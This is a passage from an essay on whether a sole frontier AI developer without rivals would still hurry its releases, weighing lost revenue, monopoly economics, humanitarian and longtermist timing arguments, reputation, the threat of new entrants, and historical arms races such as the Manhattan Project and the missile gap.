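Customers find faults and uses that a company's own testers miss. A developer that delays a release also delays learning about them and improving the product. A sole developer therefore has a financial reason to release early, and perhaps a safety reason too, since some of the faults will be dangerous.

A developer can learn a good deal from its own staff and a few partners before a full release, which weakens this reason. Additional users teach it less and less, while a dangerous fault does more damage the more people have access. A sole developer that wanted only to learn would probably release early to a few customers and late to everyone else.

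### What a six-week delay would cost

The most direct financial reason for speed is the revenue that a developer misses while it waits. Anthropic's results allow a rough estimate. Its revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. Suppose that growth would continue at that rate, but a delay shifts the whole growth path back by six weeks:

- Without the delay, revenue in the next quarter would be 17 × 1.47, or about $25 billion.
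- Six weeks is 0.46 of a 13-week quarter, so with the delay only 0.54 of a quarter's growth would take place. Revenue would be 17 × 1.47^0.54, or about $21 billion.
- The delay therefore costs about $4 billion in that quarter, or 16% of the quarter's revenue.

The company would stay six weeks behind in later quarters, so the delay would keep costing it money. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, the delay would cost about $32 billion over four quarters. If growth slowed to 30%, then 20%, then 10%, it would cost about $13 billion. Slower growth seems more likely, since Anthropic's growth had already fallen from 144% to 47% in a single quarter and the company expects it to decline further.

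These figures assume that all the growth comes from new models. Anthropic credits its rise in revenue over the past year to new models and products. But customers also find new uses for models they already have, and a price cut can bring in business without a new model. According to Dina, Bloomberg's reporters attributed OpenAI's strong third quarter to price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents as well as to new models. If half of Anthropic's growth would have happened without new models, the loss in the next quarter would be about $2 billion.

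A new model doesn't guarantee growth either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, but its revenue stayed flat. The Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed the model's poor reception. A developer that rushes out a disappointing model may gain nothing by releasing it weeks earlier.

The estimate also assumes that customers keep paying for the old model until the new one arrives, as most of a sole developer's customers would. A developer with rivals loses more from a delay. *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技), describes a hypothetical company that delays a release by three months for safety checks while a competitor launches its next model a week later. The company loses software developers, business customers and its investors' confidence.

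A delay would postpone more revenue for a sole developer than for one of several competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, though they count revenue differently, and both were growing at nearly 50% a quarter. If a merged company kept growing at that rate, a six-week delay would cost it about $6.5 billion in the first quarter.

Whether such sums would make a developer rush depends on how much it would lose in an accident. The $13 billion estimate is of lost revenue, so treating it all as lost profit overstates the cost of waiting. At that cost, if an accident would destroy a company worth $1 trillion, six weeks of testing pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that accident by 1.3 percentage points. If the accident would cost the company only $50 billion, because most of the harm fell on other people, the testing would have to lower the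 chance by 26 points.

### Why a monopolist might be slower

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason in 1962 to expect a monopolist to hurry less than a newcomer. A monopolist already makes money from its old product. When it releases a better one, customers switch, and the new profits largely replace the old ones. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its old model and would earn $14 billion from a new one. It gains only $4 billion by introducing the new model. A newcomer with the same new model would earn less, say $8 billion, because the monopolist would keep selling the old model at a lower price. But the newcomer has no old profits to replace, so it gains the full $8 billion. If the new model cost $6 billion a year to develop and run, the newcomer would build it and the monopolist would not.

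By the same numbers, each month of delay costs the newcomer about $670 million and the monopolist about $330 million, so the monopolist gives up less money by testing for longer. It also has more to lose from an accident if the public or the government responds by shutting down its old model along with the new one.

The replacement effect slows a developer less when more of the new model's profit is new. Old profits make up most of the $14 billion in the example, but they would make up little of a new model's profit in a market that is growing very fast. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, so even if all of the old revenue had disappeared, the company would still have gained more than $15 billion. A monopolist expecting that much growth would be nearly as eager as a newcomer. The effect should become important only once growth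 slows and most potential customers are already paying.

Arrow's comparison also assumes that the monopolist can keep its $10 billion by doing nothing. If a newcomer might soon appear, the monopolist has those profits to defend as well as the extra $4 billion to gain, and it may hurry to innovate before the newcomer does.

Research costs strengthen the case for slowness. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, argues that an industry-wide pause could help overstretched AI companies recover and put profits ahead of progress. According to Anthropic's accounts, it spent $9.7 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, or about 60% of its revenue. At that rate, six weeks of research compute costs $2.2 billion, more than half of the $4 billion in revenue that a six-week delay might cost. Anthropic would save only part of this under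 its present contracts, because it has to pay for some compute whether it uses it or not. A sole developer without such contracts could slow its research and keep the money.

### Sales that compete with earlier sales

Arrow's argument works best if the old product keeps bringing in money, which is not true of every monopoly. In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist who sells something durable competes with its own past sales.

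Coase imagined one person who owns all the land in a country. The owner would like to sell some of it at a high price and keep the rest off the market. But once the first buyers have paid, the owner can earn more by selling another part at a lower price, and then another. Buyers can foresee this, so they refuse to pay the high price. If the owner can cut prices quickly enough, the price falls almost at once to the competitive level, even though the owner has no rivals.

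A company that sells durable products has a reason to keep bringing out new ones. If an AI developer sold each customer a permanent copy of its model, revenue would stop once everyone had bought a copy, until the developer had something better to sell. It would also have little reason to protect the value of the old copies, since customers had already paid for them. It could therefore be in a great hurry to release the next version even if nobody else made AI models.

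Coase saw that a monopolist could escape the problem by renting out the product instead of selling it. Landowners who rent out their land lose money on every plot when rents fall, so they have a reason to keep rents high. Frontier developers mostly rent out access to their models. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from charges for use and the rest from subscriptions. A customer who used Claude yesterday has to pay again to use it today, so the old model keeps earning money until the new one replaces it. Customers also have little reason to wait for a lower price, because they can pay for what they need now and still benefit from a price cut later.

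The pressure Coase described is therefore weak for developers that charge by use. It would be stronger for a company that sold copies of its models outright. Multi-year contracts are a partial exception because they fix some of a customer's spending in advance, and Anthropic has been trying to sign more of them. But even customers with these contracts pay for continued access, not for a copy they can keep.

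### What would remain without rivals

A developer that lost its competitors today would be in a different position from one that never had any, because it would still have the contracts it signed while competing.

| Financial pressure | If the rivals disappeared now | If there had never been rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue missed during a delay | Remains, but customers wait instead of leaving | Remains, but customers wait |
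| Payments for compute, leases and debt | Remain, but higher prices make them easier to meet | Probably much smaller |
| Chips that lose value | Remains | Remains, probably for fewer chips |
| Investors who expect growth | Weaker, since a delay no longer means lost ground | Weaker, with less spending to recover |
| Learning from customers' use | Remains | Remains |
| Customers lost to a competitor | Disappears | Never arises |

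Several of these pressures would weaken, mainly because a sole developer could charge more. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, and a sole developer would have less need to offer them. It could also raise prices. An increase of about a fifth would make up for the $4 billion that a six-week delay might cost in the next quarter, if customers used its models as much as before. A developer with close rivals would lose business to them if it raised prices that much.

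It is harder to tell how much of the spending rivals caused. According to Hess, OpenAI increased its planned compute to give its models an edge while companies were competing hard for computing power. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Both accounts suggest that rivalry drove a large part of the spending. But the companies also need compute to serve their customers, and a sole developer would have all of those customers to itself. Competition probably accounts for more of the research compute than of the compute that serves customers. Research made up most of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

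Some of the rush would therefore continue for years after a merger. The merged company would owe what both companies had promised, and Anthropic's commitments alone run to 2045. A government that arranged the merger could relieve this pressure by taking over the contracts or giving the company longer to pay. If the company had to pay the debts out of its own revenue, it would have a strong reason to keep growing quickly, even though the competition that led to them had ended.

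## The case that reputation and mission would keep it hurrying

Even a sole developer with no debts might hurry if the people running it believed that AI would save lives. About 170,000 people die every day. If AI could prevent those deaths, about five million people would die during each month of delay, whether or not anyone else was building the technology.

Amodei connects this argument to his own family. His father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time and, three or four years later, roughly 95% of the time. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025), Amodei said the death taught him "the urgency of solving the relevant problems". In September 2026 he wrote that he had survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago, and that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five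 to ten years.

Altman made a similar appeal in *Abundant Intelligence*, a 2025 blog post in which he called for far more computing power. He wrote that with enough of it, AI might work out how to cure cancer or tutor every student on Earth, and that nobody would want to choose between the two.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay in favor of acceleration, estimates that a ten-year delay would mean nearly a billion deaths that AI might have prevented. (At today's death rate, the figure would be about 620 million.) Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* disputes the promise of cures, but says that if it were true, anyone who wanted to slow AI down would be "essentially letting people die".

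### What a month of delay costs

About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, or 0.06% a month. Suppose a new AI would end these deaths if it worked, but might kill everyone if it went wrong. In a month's delay, about 0.06% of people would die whom the AI could have saved. Among people alive today, a month spent making the AI safer would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.06 percentage points.

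How long to wait therefore depends on how much each month of testing reduces the danger. Suppose the AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone, and each month of testing halves that chance. The first month cuts the risk by 1.5 percentage points, the fifth by 0.09 and the sixth by 0.05. A developer that cared only about saving lives would test for five months, about three times as long as the median lead at the frontier in recent years. If each month of testing removed only a hundredth of the danger, the first month would cut the risk by 0.03 points, and the same developer would launch at once. The humanitarian argument supports speed only if the danger is already small or testing does little to reduce it.

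This calculation treats all deaths as equally bad and averages over everyone alive. The break-even point moves if we change those assumptions:

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a month's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends ordinary deaths | 0.06 points |
| AI cures diseases but does not slow ageing | 0.02 points |
| AI ends ordinary deaths and makes life twice as good, and people discount the future by 3% a year | 0.18 points |
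| AI ends ordinary deaths, for a 40-year-old in a rich country | 0.02 points |
| AI ends ordinary deaths, for an 80-year-old in a rich country | 0.4 points |

The second row assumes that the people AI saves would gain ten years of life on average, while the average person would lose 40 in a catastrophe. In the third row, waiting also postpones a better life for everyone. The last two rows use annual death rates of about 0.2% at age 40 and 5% at age 80.

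Amodei and Altman are both in their early forties. If they cared only about their own survival, they should be more patient than the average person would want them to be, so a wish to live longer does little to explain why they would hurry.

### If future people count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a much larger loss from delay. He estimated that our local group of galaxy clusters could support about 10²³ people at a time. By his most cautious estimate, humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives with every second it delays settling there.

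Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes a tiny part of the future, while extinction would waste all of it. If the future lasts more than a billion years, one per cent of it is more than ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of that length. On this view, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by even a hundred-millionth of a percentage point.

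Waiting is also risky because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching advanced AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. If those other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. The model includes no rival, so under it even a public-spirited sole developer has a reason to launch before its AI is completely safe.

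*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes two objections to Bostrom's 2003 argument. One is that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. The other is that an AI that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid that left the Earth lifeless, might build its own civilisation and spread through space. The loss would then be the eight billion people now alive rather than the whole future. The second objection works only if the AI's civilisation would be about as valuable as ours. Anyone who saw even a modest chance that it would be worthless would still find Bostrom's numbers overwhelming.

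*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both positions are consistent with the deaths-per-month calculation, in which a one-year delay is justified only if it cuts the risk by about 0.75 points, and a ten-year delay only if it cuts it by about 7.5.

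It disagrees with people who want to slow down mainly about facts. It puts the risk of extinction very low and expects delay to do little to reduce that risk, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through wide use. But improving safety this way requires accidents that people survive and can learn from, so it helps least with the kind of catastrophe that would justify a long delay.

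### The best time to launch for people alive today

Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who cared mainly about those now alive should give more weight to speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he works out how much more. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model offers only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if

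(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%.

A developer can also wait and make the AI safer. In the next model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining danger each year, and people continue to die in the meantime. The table gives some of the waiting times that maximise life expectancy.

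| Share of the danger removed each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk at the start | 50% risk at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come when the danger is high and safety work reduces it slowly. Waiting is pointless if safety work achieves nothing, and a short wait is enough if it works very quickly.

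Bostrom then adds a 3% discount rate and some aversion to gambling with one's life, and assumes life is twice as good after the launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8.4 years, after which the launch still has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom's assumed death rate overstates the harm of a short wait. He sets it at one in 40, or 2.5% a year, so that the average person has 40 years left. The actual rate is about 0.75%, because much of the world's population is young. Those people will die at higher rates later, but the lower figure is more accurate over a wait of a year or two. With that figure, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 2.4 years instead of the seven months in the table.

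In another version of the model, the speed of safety work can change. Bostrom assumes that safety improves fastest in the first months after the system exists, because researchers can learn most once they have it to study. The best plan is often to build the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A sole developer that followed this advice would still rush through training, but it would wait before release.

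Bostrom sees a danger that a developer without rivals would wait too long. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take precautions, partly because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Without a competitor, the people in charge could decide at every planned launch date to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would probably prevent this.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

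In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out consent and what people want for future generations. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

Readers raised related objections in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Another argued that, by the paper's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity might have died out long ago if they had.

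Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the focus on existing people as a complete moral view, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. He agrees that concern for one's children favours a longer wait, and adds that concern for one's parents favours a shorter one. The answer to the point about earlier generations is that their chance of success was close to zero, so under his formula they should not have gambled. This answer relies on our estimate of our own odds being accurate.

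These objections are strong reasons to think a developer has no right to take this gamble on everyone's behalf. They are less useful for predicting what a sole developer would do, because that depends on whether its leaders accept the argument.

### Whether AI would bring the cures

All these calculations assume that AI would end most deaths soon after its launch. OpenAI's own paper on the subject gives reasons to doubt this: clinical development of an innovative drug takes a median of 8.3 years, and only 7.9% of drugs that enter the first phase of human trials win approval. Treatments for ageing would probably take longest. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* explains that researchers would have to follow large numbers of patients for decades to show that such a treatment reduced deaths.

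There are also limits to how much AI can speed up the research that comes before trials. According to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, scientists need data from living animals to see how several organ systems work together in disease, and more computing power would not get them that data much faster. In March 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reported that the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly found AI "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry. AI models have improved a great deal since then, but better models do not shorten a ten-year trial.

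Delay can do harm even when trials are slow. If a cure needs eight years of trials after AI discovers it, discovering it a month later still makes the cure a month late. Delay is harmless only if something else would hold the cure up anyway. If hospitals can test 100 drugs at a time and 500 are already waiting, another promising drug will join the queue whether it arrives this month or next. A developer that believed trials were the bottleneck could therefore save more lives by helping to speed them up than by launching its next model early.

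People with a personal stake in a cure also disagree about speed. The computer scientist Emma Pierson carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of cancer, but in her 2026 essay, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she wants AI to slow down. She argues that many of the barriers to curing cancer have nothing to do with a lack of intelligence, and that researchers haven't made full use of the AI they already have.

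### Credit, blame and legacy

Bostrom lists "glory, profit, influence" among the personal reasons someone might have for speeding up superintelligence. Haggstrom suspects that Amodei is driven more by "glory and ambition" than by money, mainly because Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* ends in a heroic tone. Tone is weak evidence of motive, and Amodei has since called for the whole industry to slow down.

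The desire to be first should matter much less to a sole developer, which will be first however long it takes. Charles Darwin, for example, wrote out his theory of natural selection in 1844 and left it unpublished for 14 years. In June 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper containing the same idea. Darwin's friends presented both men's work within weeks, and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* the following year. Darwin had other reasons to wait, and this is only one case, but it fits the view that people hurry to be first mainly when someone else might beat them.

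A leader can want to be the person who launches a successful AI even without rivals. Suppose a chief executive cares only about this and has a 10% chance of leaving the job in any year. Each month of delay then reduces the expected glory by about 0.9%. If an accident would completely destroy the executive's reputation, a month of testing has to cut the chance of an accident by about 0.9 percentage points to be worth it. That is about 14 times the cut that the humanitarian calculation requires. However, many accidents would ruin a reputation without killing everyone, so a month of testing may prevent more reputation-ruining accidents than accidents that kill everyone.

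Fear of blame is a reason to slow down, and it probably affects a sole developer more, because a sole developer can't share the blame for an accident by saying it followed the same practices as everyone else. The public also notices harm from accidents more than harm from delay. If a cure arrives a month late, the people who die don't know that an earlier launch would have saved them, but the victims of an accident know whom to blame. Drug regulators face the same imbalance, and critics have long accused them of being too slow as a result.

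Fear of blame does little to prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to blame the developer. A sole developer that cared about its reputation might therefore work hard to avoid embarrassing accidents while taking too little care to avoid extinction.

A developer might also hurry to protect its reputation with recruits, if researchers want to work wherever the most advanced models are. There is little systematic evidence about this, and Anthropic's founding suggests other motives. In an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *The AI Tsunami Is Here*, Amodei says that he and some colleagues left OpenAI because they had their own vision of how to make AI and what a company should stand for. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei also doubted the sincerity of leaders at rival companies. A few founders may not be typical of researchers. In any case, a sole developer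 would have less need to impress recruits, because anyone who wanted to work on frontier models would have to work there.

### Would the mission survive without rivals?

Founders often want AI to bring benefits such as cures, and they also want to build it before someone worse does. Only the first mission would still make sense if every competitor disappeared.

Amodei has expressed both. He said in the same interview that he turned to AI because he thought it might solve problems in biology. He worked at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI, so his interest in cures came before the present race. But he also writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", which is an argument about rivals. He rejects as an "outrageous lie" the claim that he thinks only he can build AI safely.

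OpenAI began with a similar mix. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public through a lawsuit, Altman wrote that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Such a mission can also create a race. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google and started a company to compete with it, and Anthropic's founders then did the same with OpenAI.

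A belief in the benefits of AI can lead to caution too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic delayed releasing its first model to avoid starting a race. In September 2026 he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If AI would otherwise prevent most deaths, a two-year delay would mean about 120 million more deaths. Someone who expects such cures from AI and still favours the delay must think that it would lower the risk a good deal, or that the cures do not depend on the next two years of progress.

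The protest group Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if all the others credibly do the same (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). This promise would help separate the two missions. Executives who hurry only because of their rivals would lose nothing by making it, but those who hurry to save patients would have a reason to refuse, because people would go on dying during the pause.

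Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown falls between these positions, because it would not halt training or technical progress. It is consistent with blaming rivals for much of the rush but still wanting to move fairly quickly without them. It would also suit a company that needed its revenue to keep growing, so we cannot infer from it how much of the remaining hurry comes from the mission.

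## The case that rivals are never fully absent

A developer with no competitors could still rush if it feared that one might appear or wrongly believed that one already existed. Removing its known rivals would then slow it down less than we might expect.

### Keeping a newcomer out

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why a monopolist might rush to develop a product it would otherwise be in no hurry to sell. Because of the replacement effect, the monopolist in the earlier example gains only $4 billion a year by replacing a model that earns $10 billion with one that earns $14 billion.

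Now suppose that a newcomer will bring out the new model if the monopolist does not. The newcomer would earn $8 billion a year, and the monopolist's profit from the old model would fall to $3 billion. The monopolist would earn $14 billion a year if it brought out the new model first, so being first is worth $11 billion a year to it.

Gilbert and Newbery imagined the two companies competing for a patent that goes to whichever spends more. The newcomer would spend at most $8 billion a year, because that is all it could earn. The monopolist could match that and still have $6 billion left, twice what it would have if the newcomer won. It can afford to outspend the newcomer because competition would lower prices, leaving the two companies with less combined than the monopolist earns alone.

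The threat of a newcomer can give the monopolist reason to hurry even if one is unlikely to appear soon. A month's delay costs this monopolist about $330 million in postponed profit. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each month that a newcomer gets the patent first and keeps it for five years, which would cost the monopolist $55 billion. Each month of delay then adds an expected loss of $1.1 billion, more than three times the cost of postponing the profit.

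An incumbent may rush more when it does not know how strong a newcomer is. In *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*, Hsu and Lambrecht model a monopolist that does not know its challenger's investment cost. They find that even a small chance of losing the patent can make the monopolist invest inefficiently early. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams usually take more care when they know less about capabilities, but they are unsure of their own capabilities as well as their rivals'.

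### Objections to Gilbert and Newbery

Gilbert and Newbery assumed that the company that spends most is certain to win. Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, assumed that spending only raises the chance of a discovery. This gives the monopolist, unlike the newcomer, a reason to hold back, because the monopolist keeps its old profits until someone succeeds. If the new product would make the old one worthless, the monopolist spends less on research than the newcomer. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, replies that if the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, the monopolist may invest at more than twice the newcomer's rate.

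This dispute is about which company spends more, but the more important question for a sole developer is whether the threat of a newcomer makes it hurry at all. In both models, the monopolist has more reason to invest when a newcomer is likely to succeed.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery had ignored that a patent can be sold. In the example, the patent is worth $8 billion a year to the newcomer and $11 billion to the monopolist, so the newcomer could sell it to the monopolist at a price that suited both. But the monopolist would still pay at least $8 billion a year for something it could have developed itself, so it would have nearly as much reason to be first. The monopolist also could not expect to buy out a foreign government.

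If there are many ways into the market, the monopolist may give up trying to block them. Suppose either of two patents would let a newcomer in. Winning both would cost the monopolist $16 billion a year, more than the $14 billion it would earn. It would do better to let the newcomer in and keep $3 billion. A sole developer might therefore rush if it had a few possible rivals but see no point in rushing if it had many.

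The threat also affects some decisions more than others. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) point out that a monopolist in Gilbert and Newbery's model may patent a new technology and then leave it unused, so it hurries to invent the product but not to sell it. An AI developer cannot do quite the same, because an unreleased model does not stop anyone else from building a similar one. But it can still keep its lead by training the next model quickly and using it internally, without releasing anything early.

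### Who might enter

Former employees can become new rivals. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and other former OpenAI leaders started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. A sole developer that slowed down might lose its most impatient researchers to a start-up. But those researchers would need a lot of computing power, and a government that had deliberately created a single developer could deny it to them.

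Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are already close behind the leaders. They can learn from a leader's products by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to three Chinese companies, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

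A release can also help competitors even if they copy nothing. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed that models became much more capable when they used more computing power to reason before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. A sole developer worried about imitators would therefore have a reason to delay its releases.

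Thieves could catch up even faster. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level scale of computer security, and AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three. Only level five would protect a company from a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A state that stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the leader's best model however fast the leader had been moving, so the leader would do better to spend time on security than on moving faster.

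Speed helps most against a competitor that does its own research and would continue if the leader stopped. Foreign companies and governments are the most important competitors of this kind, because they would remain even if American developers merged.

### Germany's missing bomb

States have several times raced against rivals that were much weaker than they believed, or not competing at all. In the best-known example, many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. But German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence team, found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to completing a bomb.

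The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Its Los Alamos laboratory tested the first bomb ten weeks later, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, testified in 1954 that the staff had never worked harder to save time than after the surrender.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat did leave the Manhattan Project. He had stayed partly because the Germans might have found a shortcut to the bomb, as he explains in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned in late 1944 that they had given up long before, he asked to go home, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

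In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat gives several reasons why colleagues who had also feared a German bomb stayed on. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed the project should have stopped but worried about their careers. Most of the scientists, in his view, had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

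The people in charge of the Manhattan Project had further motives. Rotblat recalls that General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Officials also had to justify spending about $2 billion. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that the project would be investigated relentlessly if it failed.

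Of these motives, only concern about the Soviet Union involved a possible future rival, and the Soviets did not test a bomb until August 1949. The war with Japan was a reason to hurry because people were dying every week, and the humanitarian argument gives an AI developer a similar reason. Curiosity, careers and the fear of embarrassment could affect even a developer that expected no rivals. The project is therefore good evidence that people can keep rushing after the rival that made them start is gone, but weaker evidence that fear of the next rival was the reason.

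The project also gives some evidence of how much risk a developer without rivals will accept. Its scientists had discussed whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, the physicist Hans Bethe was convinced that it could not, but others were less sure. In Polborn's model, a single developer chooses a safer technology than it would with competitors. Yet the United States went ahead with the test when nobody else was close to having a bomb. Most of the physicists probably thought the danger negligible by then, so they may not have thought they were taking much of a risk.

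The hurry to build atomic bombs eased after Japan surrendered. The United States was the only country that had them for the next four years, and it built few in the first two, with about nine in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test, President Truman publicly ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The earlier slowness was partly due to scientists returning to universities and trouble with the reactors that made plutonium. Even so, a possible future rival seems to have created much less urgency than an actual one.

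### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The next year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting about Soviet missile production. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

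The missile gap favoured the United States. In September 1961, American intelligence used photographs from its new spy satellites to cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably even lower.

The build-up continued after the discovery. Kennedy's government had already sped up its missile programmes, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Satellites could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961 but not how many it would build by 1967, so McNamara had planned for as many as it was able to build.

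Besides fear of future missiles, the build-up also had domestic causes. Air Force commanders wanted thousands of missiles, and Kennedy had campaigned on a promise to close the gap. But the build-up helped create the rival that Americans feared. The Soviet Union responded to its inferiority by secretly placing missiles in Cuba in 1962 and then building many more at home. By 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

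### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. In 1972 both the United States and the Soviet Union signed an international treaty banning such weapons, but the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were still making these weapons in secret.

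They were wrong, because the United States had destroyed its stocks and converted or closed its facilities. Alibek learned this in December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation that inspected former American weapons sites. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted the delegation to report evidence of an American programme. He resigned soon afterwards. President Yeltsin ordered an end to the Russian programme in April 1992, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

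We cannot be sure the Soviet leaders shared Alibek's belief. If they thought the Americans had really stopped, they may have seen a chance to gain an advantage no one could match. Either belief could explain a secret expansion. The treaty made the problem worse because it did not provide for inspections, so a suspicious official had no reliable way to find out that the rival was gone. The inspection convinced Alibek that the Americans had stopped, but it came just as the Soviet Union was collapsing, so we cannot tell whether better information alone would have ended the programme.

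These three cases are famous because the hurry continued, so we cannot tell from them how often states keep hurrying after losing a rival. Nixon, by contrast, gave up a whole class of weapons without first checking that the Soviet Union had done so, partly because the United States could rely on its nuclear weapons instead.

### Does talk of a race with China create one?

Some researchers think that the United States is making a similar mistake about China. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the two countries are not yet racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that an American decision to race could make China do the same. They note that governments invest little in the most advanced systems, researchers still move between countries, and many leading models are free to download, none of which they would expect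 in a real race.

They set out the argument as a game between two countries. The table shows what one country gets for each combination of the two countries' choices. The first number in each cell reflects the view of people who favour racing, and the second reflects Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revisions.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, unchanged | 0, unchanged |
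| Race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

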